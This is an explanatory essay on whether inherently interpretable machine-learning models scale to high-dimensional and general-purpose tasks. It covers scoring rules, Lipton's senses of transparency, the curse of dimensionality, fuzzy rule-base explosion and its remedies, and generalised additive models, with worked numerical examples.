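# Does interpretability by construction scale to high-dimensional, general-purpose tasks?

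## What "interpretable by construction" means, and what it would mean to scale

A machine-learning model is interpretable by construction when its builders restrict its form in advance so that a person can read how it gets from its inputs to its answer. Short tables of points and small decision trees are examples. Most of today's best-known AI systems are not interpretable in this way, because they are neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic with unlabeled settings learned in training. It is an open question whether interpretable models can perform as well as unreadable ones as the number of inputs grows and the task widens from making one prediction to handling anything a user can put into words.

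*FasterRisk* (2022) introduces an algorithm that learns scoring rules from data. One of these, at the readable end of the range, is a ten-line rule for the risk that a borrower will default. The data for this rule come from the American credit-scoring company FICO. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), they cover 10,459 customers who asked for a home-equity credit line, with 23 inputs for each, and default means falling more than 90 days behind on payments within 24 months.

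Each line of the rule is a condition with points attached. For example, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 68 meets two conditions worth 2 points each. The applicant's accounts are only 48 months old on average, which adds 2 points, and only 30% of them are instalment loans, which takes away 1. The applicant also has 20 satisfactory accounts, no late payments, a last credit inquiry three months ago, and half of the available revolving credit in use, none of which affects the score. The total is 5, which a table beneath the rule converts into a 65.8% risk of default. If the same applicant were using only 30% of the revolving credit, another line would take off 2 points and the risk would be 50.0%.

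A large language model also works by elementary arithmetic, but it has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025) notes that a single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, far too many for a person to follow. Even someone who could follow them all would not find a line that means "the accounts are young".

### Glass boxes, black boxes and explanations after the fact

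A glass-box model is one whose computation, or a stated part of it, people can read without a second model to explain it. Molnar attributes this readability to the training algorithm, which must search only among models of a readable form. Ordinary linear regression, for example, searches only among weighted sums of the inputs.

A model is a black box if its computation is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Rudin (2018) draws this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the owner published it. Publishing a neural network's weights helps much less, because anyone can download them and still not understand the computation. Only this kind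 of complexity bears on whether interpretability by construction scales.

People who want to know why a black box gave an answer usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The method may fit a simple model to the black box's answers around one case, or highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected the label. Rudin's argument against black boxes in high-stakes decisions starts from the difference between such an explanation and the model's actual computation.

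The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Molnar notes that multiplying each input of a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which usually count as a post-hoc technique. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful test, which is that the readable components must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Raising one line of the loan rule from 2 points to 3 changes applicants' scores, whereas repainting the shading on the photograph does not change the classifier's label.

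### Three senses of transparency

"Readable" can still mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three senses of transparency that later surveys have kept.

The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan rule meets it. Lipton stresses that no family of models meets it automatically, because human capacity is limited and a long rule list or a deep tree can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. The result also depends on whether one considers the whole model or a single prediction. A balanced decision tree with 12 yes-or-no questions on each path has 4,096 possible endings, too many for most readers to take in, but any single prediction takes only 12 steps to follow.

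A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own. This depends on the inputs as much as on the model. One line of the loan rule subtracts 5 points when the number of months since the last credit inquiry is −8 or less, which makes no sense until the reader learns that −8 is the data set's code for a missing value. Even meaningful parts can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

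Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

A model can be interpretable in some senses and not others. In a linear model with 5,000 named inputs, each weight has a meaning and the training procedure is well understood, but nobody can hold 5,000 terms in mind, so the model is decomposable but not simulatable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) classes the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent because its procedure is clear. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the same class, and lists decision trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable.

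*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable, but this does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A reader can work through a three-line rule over anonymised inputs called V1, V2 and V3 by hand in seconds without learning anything about why it gave that answer.

### How much of the model the guarantee covers

As models grow, the practical question becomes how much of the computation a builder can guarantee that people will be able to read. This guarantee can have three different strengths.

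A whole-model guarantee means that a person can understand the entire computation, as with the loan rule. This standard is demanding. Molnar would call only very sparse linear models and very short trees "entirely interpretable", if he used the phrase at all.

A part-by-part guarantee means that every piece of the model is readable, even though the whole is too large to take in. Examples include a regression with hundreds of named inputs and a huge list of plain rules. Readers can check any piece, but they cannot be sure they understand what the pieces do together.

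An interface guarantee is weaker still, because it covers only one stated place in the model, such as a layer of named concepts that the prediction must pass through. It leaves the computation before that place uninterpreted. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built the 8-billion-parameter Steerling model on this principle. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they describe it as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and make no claim about every neuron.

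An interface can be on the computation path and still fall short. A variable's name may be incomplete. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. Part of the prediction may also bypass the named variables. Their definition therefore sets a minimum share of the prediction that the named variables must account for, and requires the rest to be reported explicitly. Without that minimum, a reader cannot tell whether the interface accounts for most of an answer or very little of it.

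### Two directions of growth

"Scale" covers two kinds of growth. Input dimension, written d, is the number of separate input values a model receives, and task breadth is the number of different kinds of task it must perform. They can grow independently. A model that diagnoses one disease from the activity of 20,000 genes has a high input dimension and a single task. A chatbot may receive a question of only ten words, but it might have to translate a phrase, work out a sum or name a capital city. More inputs mean more terms to read, and more tasks make it harder to decide in advance which concepts a reader will need.

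The number of inputs is also a poor guide to difficulty unless one knows what the inputs are. If a model takes 30 named medical measurements, a doctor can interpret an input such as a systolic blood pressure of 150 without the model. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. A green value of 143 at row 80, column 112 means nothing alone, and it may change completely if the camera moves slightly, even though the photograph still shows the same dog. A linear model over these values would have 150,528 weights, and although each would have a precise arithmetical role, none could serve as a reason for a prediction.

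Rudin makes the same division, reporting that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with naturally meaningful features, whereas in computer vision deep learning brings major gains and interpretability is much harder to define. Preparing better inputs for the simple model can narrow the gap, but it can also make that model less interpretable. Lipton cites medical time series on which linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only with features so heavily engineered that the models were no longer decomposable.

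### The curse of dimensionality

Named inputs create a separate difficulty when there are many of them, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. If we divide each input into k ranges, d inputs form a grid of k^d cells. With three ranges (low, middle and high), two inputs form 9 cells and ten form 59,049. The 23 inputs of the FICO data form about 94 billion, so its 10,459 customers can occupy at most one cell in nine million. Thirty medical measurements form about 206 trillion.

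This exponential growth in the regions, data or rules needed to cover a space is called the curse of dimensionality. *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (2026) describes it as a possible exponential growth in the trainable parameters needed for a given accuracy, and *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as an exponential growth in training examples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that the number of examples needed can exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. The three-way grid passes 10^80 cells, a common estimate of the number of atoms, at 168 inputs.

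Image classifiers still work because real data have structure, whereas the grid assumes the worst case, in which knowing the answer in one cell doesn't help predict the answer in any other. Researchers often assume that real data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. For example, most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy only a small part of the space.

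Structure in the task also helps. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it is a combination of a manageable number of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. Suppose eight inputs combine in pairs, the four results combine in pairs, and the last two results combine to give the answer. This takes seven functions of two variables each. With ten divisions per variable, the seven small grids have 700 cells in total, while a single grid over all eight inputs has 100 million. For d inputs and k divisions per variable, this pairwise structure needs (d − 1)k^2 cells instead of k^d. To approximate such a function to within an error ε, a neural network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^−d parameters, while a deep network that mirrors the composition needs on the order of d·ε^−2.

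Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this form. This is of limited use to a builder of glass-box models, for three reasons. First, a polynomial number of small functions can still be millions, which would support a part-by-part guarantee at best. Second, training may not find the compact form. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from examples of inputs and outputs alone, although examples of the intermediate steps can make the task much easier. Third, the intermediate results may be quantities that nobody has a word for. A deep network can use these to avoid the exponential growth, but a glass-box model has to find quantities that a person would recognise.

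### What it takes to match a black box

A glass-box model matches a black box if it is equally accurate on the same task, uses comparable data and computing power, and remains readable.

Whether two models are equally accurate depends on the measure. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) presents a five-line loan scorecard learned from data on 150,000 borrowers. It assigns a 2.8% risk of serious delinquency to totals of 9 or less and 14.0% to totals from 10 to 14. A lender who accepts risks up to 10% cares mostly about errors near that limit. The usual ranking measure, the chance that a random defaulter scores higher than a random non-defaulter, does not depend on where the limit is. Chi and Birbil show that a model can do well on this measure and still lead to poor decisions.

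Models should be compared using similar resources, because a mismatch can favour either side. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blaming the difference on interpretability. Results are also hard to interpret when the readable model is trained with less computing power. The language model that Madsen and colleagues trained came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but that figure alone cannot separate the effect of readability from the effect of less training. Readable models may also need more resources to train. Across 216 tabular data sets, Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly optimise for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train, and they call this extra time an "interpretability tax".

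The requirement that the model stay readable is the easiest to overlook. A rule list that grows from ten lines to ten thousand to reach parity may still be readable rule by rule, but it is no longer readable as a whole, and its accuracy score will not show this loss. The loss is also hard to measure. Billa and colleagues concluded that they could not compare readability objectively across different kinds of model, and ranked their methods mainly on predictive performance. Gao and colleagues find no accepted measure for language models either. Researchers rely on proxies such as sparsity, but a feature in a sparse network may still represent several unrelated things.

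## Fuzzy systems and the explosion of rules

Fuzzy systems, which date from the 1960s, are glass-box models made of rules in everyday words, such as "if the room is hot and humid, run the fan fast". Like the loan rule, a short list of these rules is simulatable. But the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the usual ways of preventing this either make the rules harder to read or limit what they can express.

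Fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, give the everyday words a precise meaning. A temperature of 27 °C belongs to the fuzzy set "high" to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either includes it or does not. A membership function gives that degree for every temperature. An if-then rule connects fuzzy sets of the inputs to an output. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) gives an example from the textile industry, where an expert wrote eight rules that use the temperature, the dyeing time and the dye concentration to predict how much colour polyester takes up. Under one rule, a high temperature and a low concentration give a medium colour yield.

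### A two-input controller worked by hand

Consider a controller that sets the speed of a fan from the temperature and humidity of a room. Each input has two fuzzy sets, "low" and "high". Membership in "high temperature" rises in a straight line from 0 at 20 °C to 1 at 30 °C, and membership in "high humidity" rises from 0 at 40% to 1 at 80%. Membership in "low" is 1 minus membership in "high". Four rules, one for each combination, give the fan speed as a percentage of its maximum:

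| | Humidity low | Humidity high |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature low | 0% | 30% |
| Temperature high | 60% | 90% |

Suppose the room is at 27 °C and 50% humidity. The temperature is then high to degree 0.7 and low to degree 0.3, and the humidity is high to degree 0.25 and low to degree 0.75. The controller calculates each rule's strength by multiplying the memberships in the rule's two conditions. The rule for a hot, dry room has strength 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. The other three rules have strengths of 0.175 (hot and humid), 0.225 (cool and dry) and 0.075 (cool and humid).

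The output is the average of the four speeds, weighted by these strengths: 0.525 × 60 + 0.175 × 90 + 0.225 × 0 + 0.075 × 30 = 49.5%. If the strengths did not add up to 1, the controller would also divide by their sum. A reader can check every step and see that the rule for a hot, dry room accounts for 31.5 of the 49.5 points.

This controller is a simple Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) system because its rules end in numbers. In general, a TSK rule ends in a formula that uses the inputs, such as "speed = 3 × temperature − 30". A Mamdani rule ends in another fuzzy set, as in "then the speed is fast", so the controller needs an extra step, called defuzzification, to turn the combined output sets into one number. In *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems*, Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019) judge Mamdani rules easier to interpret and TSK rules more accurate.

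TSK systems are much more popular in practice, according to *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2019). However, *NFISiS* (2025), which develops a Mamdani system for forecasting renewable energy, lists their linear formulas among the limitations of TSK models because they are hard to explain. A linear formula has three coefficients for two inputs and 785 for 784 inputs.

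### What universal approximation does and does not promise

Both kinds of system are universal approximators, meaning that with enough rules they can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. This guarantees that a sufficient set of rules exists, but puts no useful limit on its size. Halving the width of every fuzzy set can give a finer approximation, but it doubles the number of sets on each input. This multiplies the number of rules by 4 with two inputs and by about a million with 20. Wu and colleagues note that universal approximation usually requires a very large number of parameters, so the result is important in theory but may be of little use in designing real systems.

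A small number of rules does not guarantee readability either. *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (2018) describes a way to represent any bounded, non-constant function f exactly with only two rules. In a simple version, one rule outputs the function's highest value and the other its lowest. The first rule's strength at input x is (f(x) − lowest) / (highest − lowest), and the second rule receives the remaining weight, so the weighted average of the two outputs equals f(x) everywhere. But the first rule's membership function, which gives its strength at each input, is just f on a different scale, so nobody can understand the rule without understanding f.

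### How the number of rules grows

If every combination of fuzzy sets has its own rule, a system with d inputs and p sets per input needs p^d rules. This exponential growth is called the rule-base explosion. NI's *Complete rule bases*, a guide for builders of fuzzy controllers, uses the example of a vehicle with five sets for position and seven for orientation, which needs 35 rules. A third input with seven sets would raise this to 245.

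With three fuzzy sets per input, a system with 20 inputs needs about 3.5 billion rules. Reading them all at one second each would take 110 years. If the inputs are the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, the system needs about 10^374 rules.

Experts can avoid writing some of these rules, but they risk gaps and conflicts. The dyeing rules use three levels of temperature, two of time and two of concentration, which makes 12 combinations. The eight rules don't cover three of these, including both that pair a medium temperature with a low concentration. Some rules also conflict. At a medium temperature and a high concentration, one rule gives a high yield for any dyeing time, while another gives a medium yield when the time is short. Hüllermeier expects trouble with more than a handful of inputs, and remarks that even a willing expert finds it hard to write a complete and consistent set of rules.

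A program can also delete rules after creating the full grid. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026) adds up each rule's strength over all the data and removes rules whose total falls below a threshold. This helps when the data occupy a small part of the grid, but the grid must first be small enough to create. Overlapping sets also limit how many rules can be removed. In the fan controller, one reading activates four rules because each value belongs partly to two sets. With 20 inputs and the same overlap, one reading can activate 2^20 rules, more than a million, each with a tiny share of the weight. Keeping them all would leave too many for a person to read, but the program needs some of them to produce an output for that reading.

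### Hierarchies of small rule bases

Another remedy is to split one large rule base into many small ones. Ojha and colleagues trace this design to Raju, Zhou and Kisner (1991). The first unit takes two inputs and produces an intermediate value. The second combines that value with a third input, and so on until the last unit gives the answer. A system with 20 inputs therefore needs 19 two-input units. With three sets per input, each unit has 3 × 3 = 9 rules, for a total of 171 instead of 3.5 billion. A system with 784 inputs would need 7,047 rules.

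The saving depends on the task having a suitable structure. Hüllermeier writes the requirement for three inputs as f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z)), which means that the single number h(y, z) must capture everything about y and z that affects the output. Ojha and colleagues report proofs that hierarchical systems are universal approximators, but note that some functions may not split up in this way.

Readability depends on whether the intermediate values mean anything to people. In a larger version of the fan controller, one unit could combine temperature and humidity into a value people would recognise as mugginess, and a rule such as "if mugginess is high and the room is crowded, run the fan fast" would be easy to follow. But a learning algorithm might instead combine humidity with the time of day into a value u, because this fits the data better. The next rule would begin "if u is medium", and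 nobody could say what a medium u is. Every unit would still have nine short rules, but people could no longer use them to understand the decision.

Researchers have not solved this problem. Ojha and colleagues cite a 2006 survey that found little work on understanding intermediate variables, and *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2020) still lists the meaning of these variables among the difficulties in measuring interpretability. One partial safeguard is to require each unit to be monotonic, so that raising an input always moves its output in the same direction. A reader would then know whether raising u speeds up or slows down the fan, but not what u means. In 2017 Hüllermeier observed that hierarchical fuzzy systems were hard to design and that few people used them in practice.

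### The Combs method: one input per rule

In *Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration*, Combs and Andrews (1998) proposed replacing joint conditions with rules that each have one input, as in "if the temperature is high, run the fan fast", and combining the outputs of all the rules. For d inputs with p fuzzy sets each, this takes p × d rules instead of p^d. With three sets per input, 20 inputs need 60 rules and 784 inputs need 2,352.

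Their justification was that "if p and q, then r" is logically equivalent to "if p then r, or if q then r". Both are false only when p and q are true and r is false. But the second statement requires only one of its two parts to hold, whereas a controller applies all its one-input rules at once, and a reader will naturally take each of them as true.

In *Comments on "Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration"* (Mendel, Liang and Combs, 1999), Mendel and Liang called the equivalence very significant but raised four points about it. One objection was that the proof uses only true-or-false logic, while fuzzy systems reason with degrees of truth. Combs and Andrews accepted some of the points and replied that they would present their results differently.

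Dick and Kandel then criticized the approach more harshly in *Comment on "Combinatorial rule explosion eliminated by a fuzzy rule configuration"* (Dick, Kandel and Combs, 1999), calling it "mathematically invalid" and giving an example. Combs answered that they had treated two separate questions as one: whether the two forms are equivalent in fuzzy logic, and whether the method can overcome the curse of dimensionality.

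Weinschenk, Marks and Combs (2003) later made the method's limits precise in *Layered URC fuzzy systems*. They showed that one-input rules can exactly reproduce a table of joint rules if the table is additively separable, meaning that each entry is the sum of one number for each input. Each input's memberships must also add up to 1, and the outputs of the one-input rules need rescaling.

The fan controller meets the condition, because a high temperature always adds 60 points and a high humidity always adds 30. Since the system averages over the two inputs, the converted rules need outputs twice as large: 120% for a high temperature, 60% for a high humidity and 0% for the two low sets. At 27 °C and 50% humidity, the result is (0.7 × 120 + 0.25 × 60) / 2 = 49.5%, as before. But no fan can run at 120% of its maximum, so the rule for high temperatures only makes sense as a contribution to an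 average. The explanation has become a sum of separate effects, as in an additive statistical model.

Other tables have no such conversion. Suppose a controller opens a window to keep a room mild. It should open the window when the room is hot and the air outside is cool, and also when the room is cool and the air outside is hot. When both are hot or both are cool, the window should stay shut. With 1 for open and 0 for shut, separate contributions would have to satisfy four equations:

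- hot inside + cool outside = 1
- cool inside + hot outside = 1
- hot inside + hot outside = 0
- cool inside + cool outside = 0

The first two equations add up to 2 and the last two to 0, but both pairs contain the same four contributions, so no choice of numbers can satisfy all the equations. The best compromise is to leave the window half open in every case. Weinschenk and colleagues use this "exclusive or" pattern as their counterexample.

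Builders can correct the errors by adding joint rules, but in this example the corrected system needs more computation than the original table. Weinschenk and colleagues therefore add a second layer of one-input rules. The first layer converts the two inputs into measures of their midpoint and the distance between them, and the pattern is additively separable in these new values. With three fuzzy sets for each new value, the largest error is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with nine sets it falls to 0.0079.

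For the window, the distance has an obvious meaning: it measures how much the inside and outside temperatures differ. In general, though, the new values are weighted mixtures of the inputs, and the paper shows that the layered system is a generalised feed-forward neural network. The method can therefore represent interactions because it has become more like the models it was meant to replace.

Weinschenk and colleagues write that, in their experience, many rule tables in industry are additively separable and many of the others need only a few mixtures, but they give no count. A table of random numbers would need more resources in the layered form than as joint rules. A companion paper, *Avoidance of rule explosion by mapping fuzzy systems* (2003), proves that any system of joint rules has an equivalent in the Combs form, but says only that this avoids the explosion "for many problems".

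### Few rules, each with hundreds of conditions

Many systems that learn from data avoid the grid. A clustering algorithm sorts the training examples into, say, 30 groups of similar cases, and each group becomes one rule whose fuzzy sets centre on the group's typical values. The number of rules then does not have to grow with d. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026) still builds its rules by clustering, and every rule has a condition on every input.

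But each rule gets longer as d grows. For a 28 by 28 image, 30 rules contain 23,520 conditions. *Data-Driven Elastic Fuzzy Logic System Modeling* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules from high-dimensional data as "exceedingly long" and impractical for uses such as medical diagnosis.

The words in the rules also lose their fixed meaning. In a grid, "high temperature" is the same fuzzy set in every rule. A clustered system usually fits the sets of each rule separately, so 30 rules may contain 30 different curves for temperature, too many for "low", "medium" and "high" to distinguish. Hüllermeier considers the interpretability of such rules a myth. Training shapes the curves for accuracy on one random sample, so they may not match any everyday word. A model stays close to what experts have in mind when they write its rules, but people have to work out the meaning of rules that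 an algorithm writes.

Builders can shorten the rules by first reducing the number of inputs. Principal component analysis, a standard method, replaces the inputs with a smaller number of weighted mixtures, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these mixtures lose the physical meaning of the original inputs. Their own method gives each rule a different subset of the original inputs. While forming the clusters, it estimates how much each input matters to each cluster, and each cluster's rule keeps only the most important inputs. A rule that keeps five named medical measurements could be short enough for a doctor to check, though a rule that keeps five pixels would be less useful.

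### When one rule receives all the weight

Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, identified another failure, which occurs even when the number of rules is small. It concerns Gaussian membership functions, bell-shaped curves that equal exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²), where m is the centre of the set and σ is its width. To find the strength of a rule, the system multiplies the memberships for all d inputs. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the strength of rule r is exp(Z_r), where

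Z_r = −Σ (x_i − m_ri)² / 2σ_ri², summed over the d inputs.

Dividing each rule's strength by the total strength of all the rules gives its share of the weight, exp(Z_r) / Σ exp(Z_k). This is the softmax function, which neural networks often use to turn scores into probabilities. Each share depends on the differences between the exponents, which tend to grow as more inputs add terms to each sum.

Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three rules. If the exponents are −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3, the rules receive 40%, 27% and 33% of the weight, and all three contribute to the answer. If more inputs make the exponents 100 times as large, at −10, −50 and −30, the first rule receives practically all the weight and the third receives about 2 billionths.

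Small differences in fit are enough to cause this. Suppose an example fits one rule slightly better than another, and each input contributes an average of −0.10 to the first rule's exponent and −0.12 to the second's. With 10 inputs, the exponents are −1.0 and −1.2, and the better-fitting rule receives 55% of the weight. With 784 inputs, they are −78.4 and −94.1, and the other rule receives less than one part in six million.

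In an experiment on random data, Cui and colleagues counted a rule as active if it received more than 0.01% of the weight. When the fuzzy sets started with a width of about 1, the number of active rules per example fell rapidly as the number of inputs rose towards 2,000. Adding rules did not always help, because only a limited number could be active. Cui and colleagues also found that training became less stable and accuracy on new examples fell when only one rule was active, though a reader might find a single rule convenient to consult.

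Their repair, HTSK, divides each exponent by d, making it an average over the inputs instead of a sum. In the three-rule example, this cancels the hundredfold growth and restores the shares of 40%, 27% and 33%. In the 784-input example, the exponents return to −0.10 and −0.12, and the two rules receive 50.5% and 49.5%.

Cui and colleagues tested HTSK on 14 data sets with 10 to 4,955 inputs. Every system had 30 rules, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs. In this table, "ordinary TSK" means a system whose fuzzy sets start with a width of about 1.

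| Data set | Inputs | Ordinary TSK | HTSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 10 | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| Vehicle | 18 | 72.7% | 75.8% |
| Isolet | 617 | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 784 | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Colon | 2,000 | 84.7% | 94.7% |
| Gisette | 4,955 | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Average of all 14 | | 84.7% | 87.8% |

The repair helps, but the gain does not rise steadily with the number of inputs. The largest difference, on the Colon data, is also the least certain, because that data set has only 62 examples. About 19 of them are for testing, so ten percentage points correspond to two cases. Simply starting with sets five times as wide gave an average of 86.8%, which suggests much of the problem lies in the initial widths. The study compared fuzzy systems only with one another, so it does not show whether they match a black box.

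HTSK also makes the rules harder to interpret. Dividing the exponents by d has the same effect as making every fuzzy set √d times as wide, which is 28 times with 784 inputs. An input three original widths from the centre of a set would then belong to it to degree 0.994, so a condition such as "this pixel is dark" would be almost fully true of nearly every image. A reader can instead keep the original sets and treat the "and" as a kind of average, but then a rule can apply even if some of its conditions clearly fail.

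In both readings, nearly all the rules contribute to every answer. When Cui and colleagues gave HTSK 200 rules, all 200 were active for each example. Wu and colleagues had warned that a fuzzy system becomes less interpretable when each input activates too many rules.

Wu and colleagues review another result that helps explain the accuracy. A TSK system with Gaussian sets computes the same function as a suitably built mixture of experts, a model that blends the outputs of several smaller models. For the handwritten digits, the smaller models are 30 linear formulas for each digit, and the blend depends on how close the image is to each of 30 centres. A reader might have to examine 30 formulas with 785 coefficients each to find out why the system labelled an image as a 7.

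Very long products also cause a numerical problem. If 1,000 memberships are all 0.4, their product is about 10^−398, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. *High-Dimensional Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this either by adapting the membership functions to the number of inputs or by replacing the product with the smallest membership. It reports competitive performance on 18 data sets with between 1,024 and 120,450 inputs. Using the smallest membership makes rules somewhat easier to interpret, because a single condition determines how strongly each rule applies, but a rule with 120,450 conditions is still too long for anyone to read.

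### Recent results on tables, images and text

Fuzzy systems can match a strong black box on tables with hundreds of inputs. *A Self-Constructing Multi-Expert Fuzzy System for High-dimensional Data Classification* (Ren, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares a fuzzy system with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On 12 data sets with between 57 and 754 inputs, the fuzzy system's accuracy averaged 84.3% and the random forest's 84.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After random noise was added to the data, the fuzzy system was more accurate on 11 of the 12 sets. On the noisy Isolet data, for example, its accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 55.1% for the random forest.

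These results required giving up short rules. The system combines ten fuzzy classifiers with up to 30 rules each, for a total of up to 300 rules over hundreds of inputs. To explain a prediction, Ren and colleagues search for short combinations of conditions that recur in many of the active rules. On the Musk data set, which has 166 inputs, one such combination assigns the positive class when four particular inputs are extremely low. This is easy to read, but the system did not use it to make the prediction, so the explanation is post hoc even though the model is made of rules. The search also considers only classifiers that gave the correct answer, so it cannot explain what went wrong when all ten made the same mistake.

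Several systems from 2025 and 2026 aim for shorter rules instead of more inputs. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, 2025) argues that a readable system needs both sensible everyday terms and a small rule base, and builds its rules by growing a tree one split at a time. On tabular benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of leading fuzzy classifiers with much less computation, though matching other fuzzy systems is a weaker standard than matching a black box.

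Even among rule learners, writing rules in everyday linguistic terms can reduce accuracy. In *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025), a fuzzy learner produced significantly fewer rules than a competitor that didn't use such terms, but the competitor was more accurate on test data.

Images and text also raise the question of how much of a system's performance comes from its fuzzy rules. HTSK reached 98.2% accuracy on handwritten digits using the raw pixels, without help from another network, but every rule had 784 conditions. Another common approach is to have a neural network reduce the image to a few features and apply the fuzzy rules to those. Cui and colleagues mention one such system, which predicts driver fatigue by combining a convolutional network, the standard type for images, with a fuzzy system. In their tests and those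 of Ren and colleagues, another procedure turned the product reviews into lists of 300 or 400 numbers before the fuzzy rules were applied.

When a neural network reduces the input to a few features, the fuzzy rules that use them can be short. But a rule that begins "if feature 12 is high" is readable only if someone can say what feature 12 measures, and the fuzzy system provides no way to determine that. The difficult step, turning pixels or words into meaningful quantities, happens in the neural network before any of the rules apply.

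## Generalised additive models and the cost of leaving out interactions

One-input fuzzy rules turn a prediction into a sum of separate effects, and statisticians build models of this form directly. In a generalised additive model (GAM), which Hastie and Tibshirani proposed in 1986, each input has its own curve and the model adds up the heights of the curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

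Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant, and each f_i depends on only one input. The link function g sets the scale of the sum. For a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. If every f_i is a straight line, the model is a linear or logistic regression.

Suppose a hospital's model of the risk of death has b = −2.0, and the curves give one patient +0.9 for age, +0.4 for blood pressure and 0 for temperature. The sum is −0.7, which corresponds to a risk of 33%. The age curve is the same for all patients and gives the contribution of every age.

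The curves show contributions to the log-odds, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. A contribution of +0.9 raises a risk from 12% to 25%, but from 50% to 71%. A model without interactions on the log-odds scale can therefore have them on the probability scale, which is the one most readers have in mind.

### How a program finds the curves

Each curve should account only for what the other curves leave unexplained. Backfitting, the classical method, does this by starting with flat curves and updating them one at a time. To update the age curve, it subtracts the constant and all the other curves' contributions from each patient's outcome, plots the remainders against age, and draws a smooth curve through them. It then updates the blood-pressure curve in the same way, using the new age curve, and cycles through the inputs until the curves stop changing.

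Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), which Nori and colleagues released in 2019, cycle through the inputs in much smaller steps. At each step, the program fits a tiny decision tree to the current errors, using only one input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. After thousands of rounds, it adds up all the trees for each input into one curve. Each tree is a step function of that input, so the curve is too, and the program can store it as a short table.

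Ordinary boosted trees, such as those in LightGBM and CatBoost, also correct their errors in small steps. But each tree may split on several inputs, so the model can represent interactions and cannot be reduced to one curve per input. Boosted trees are a good black box to compare with EBMs because the two differ mainly in which interactions they allow.

*Neural Additive Models* (2020) uses a small neural network for each input instead of trees, trains the networks together and adds their outputs. Each network has one input and one output, so a reader can plot it as a curve and doesn't have to read its weights.

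### Why the number of inputs need not ruin the fit

An additive model avoids the curse of dimensionality, in a sense, because it needs no grid over all combinations of inputs. *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (Stone, 1985) makes this precise. Suppose the target function is smooth to degree p, roughly meaning it has p well-behaved derivatives. With n examples, the squared error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to n^(−2p/(2p+d)) if the target can be any such function of d inputs. If the target is additive, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2p/(2p+1)), where the exponent does not depend on d.

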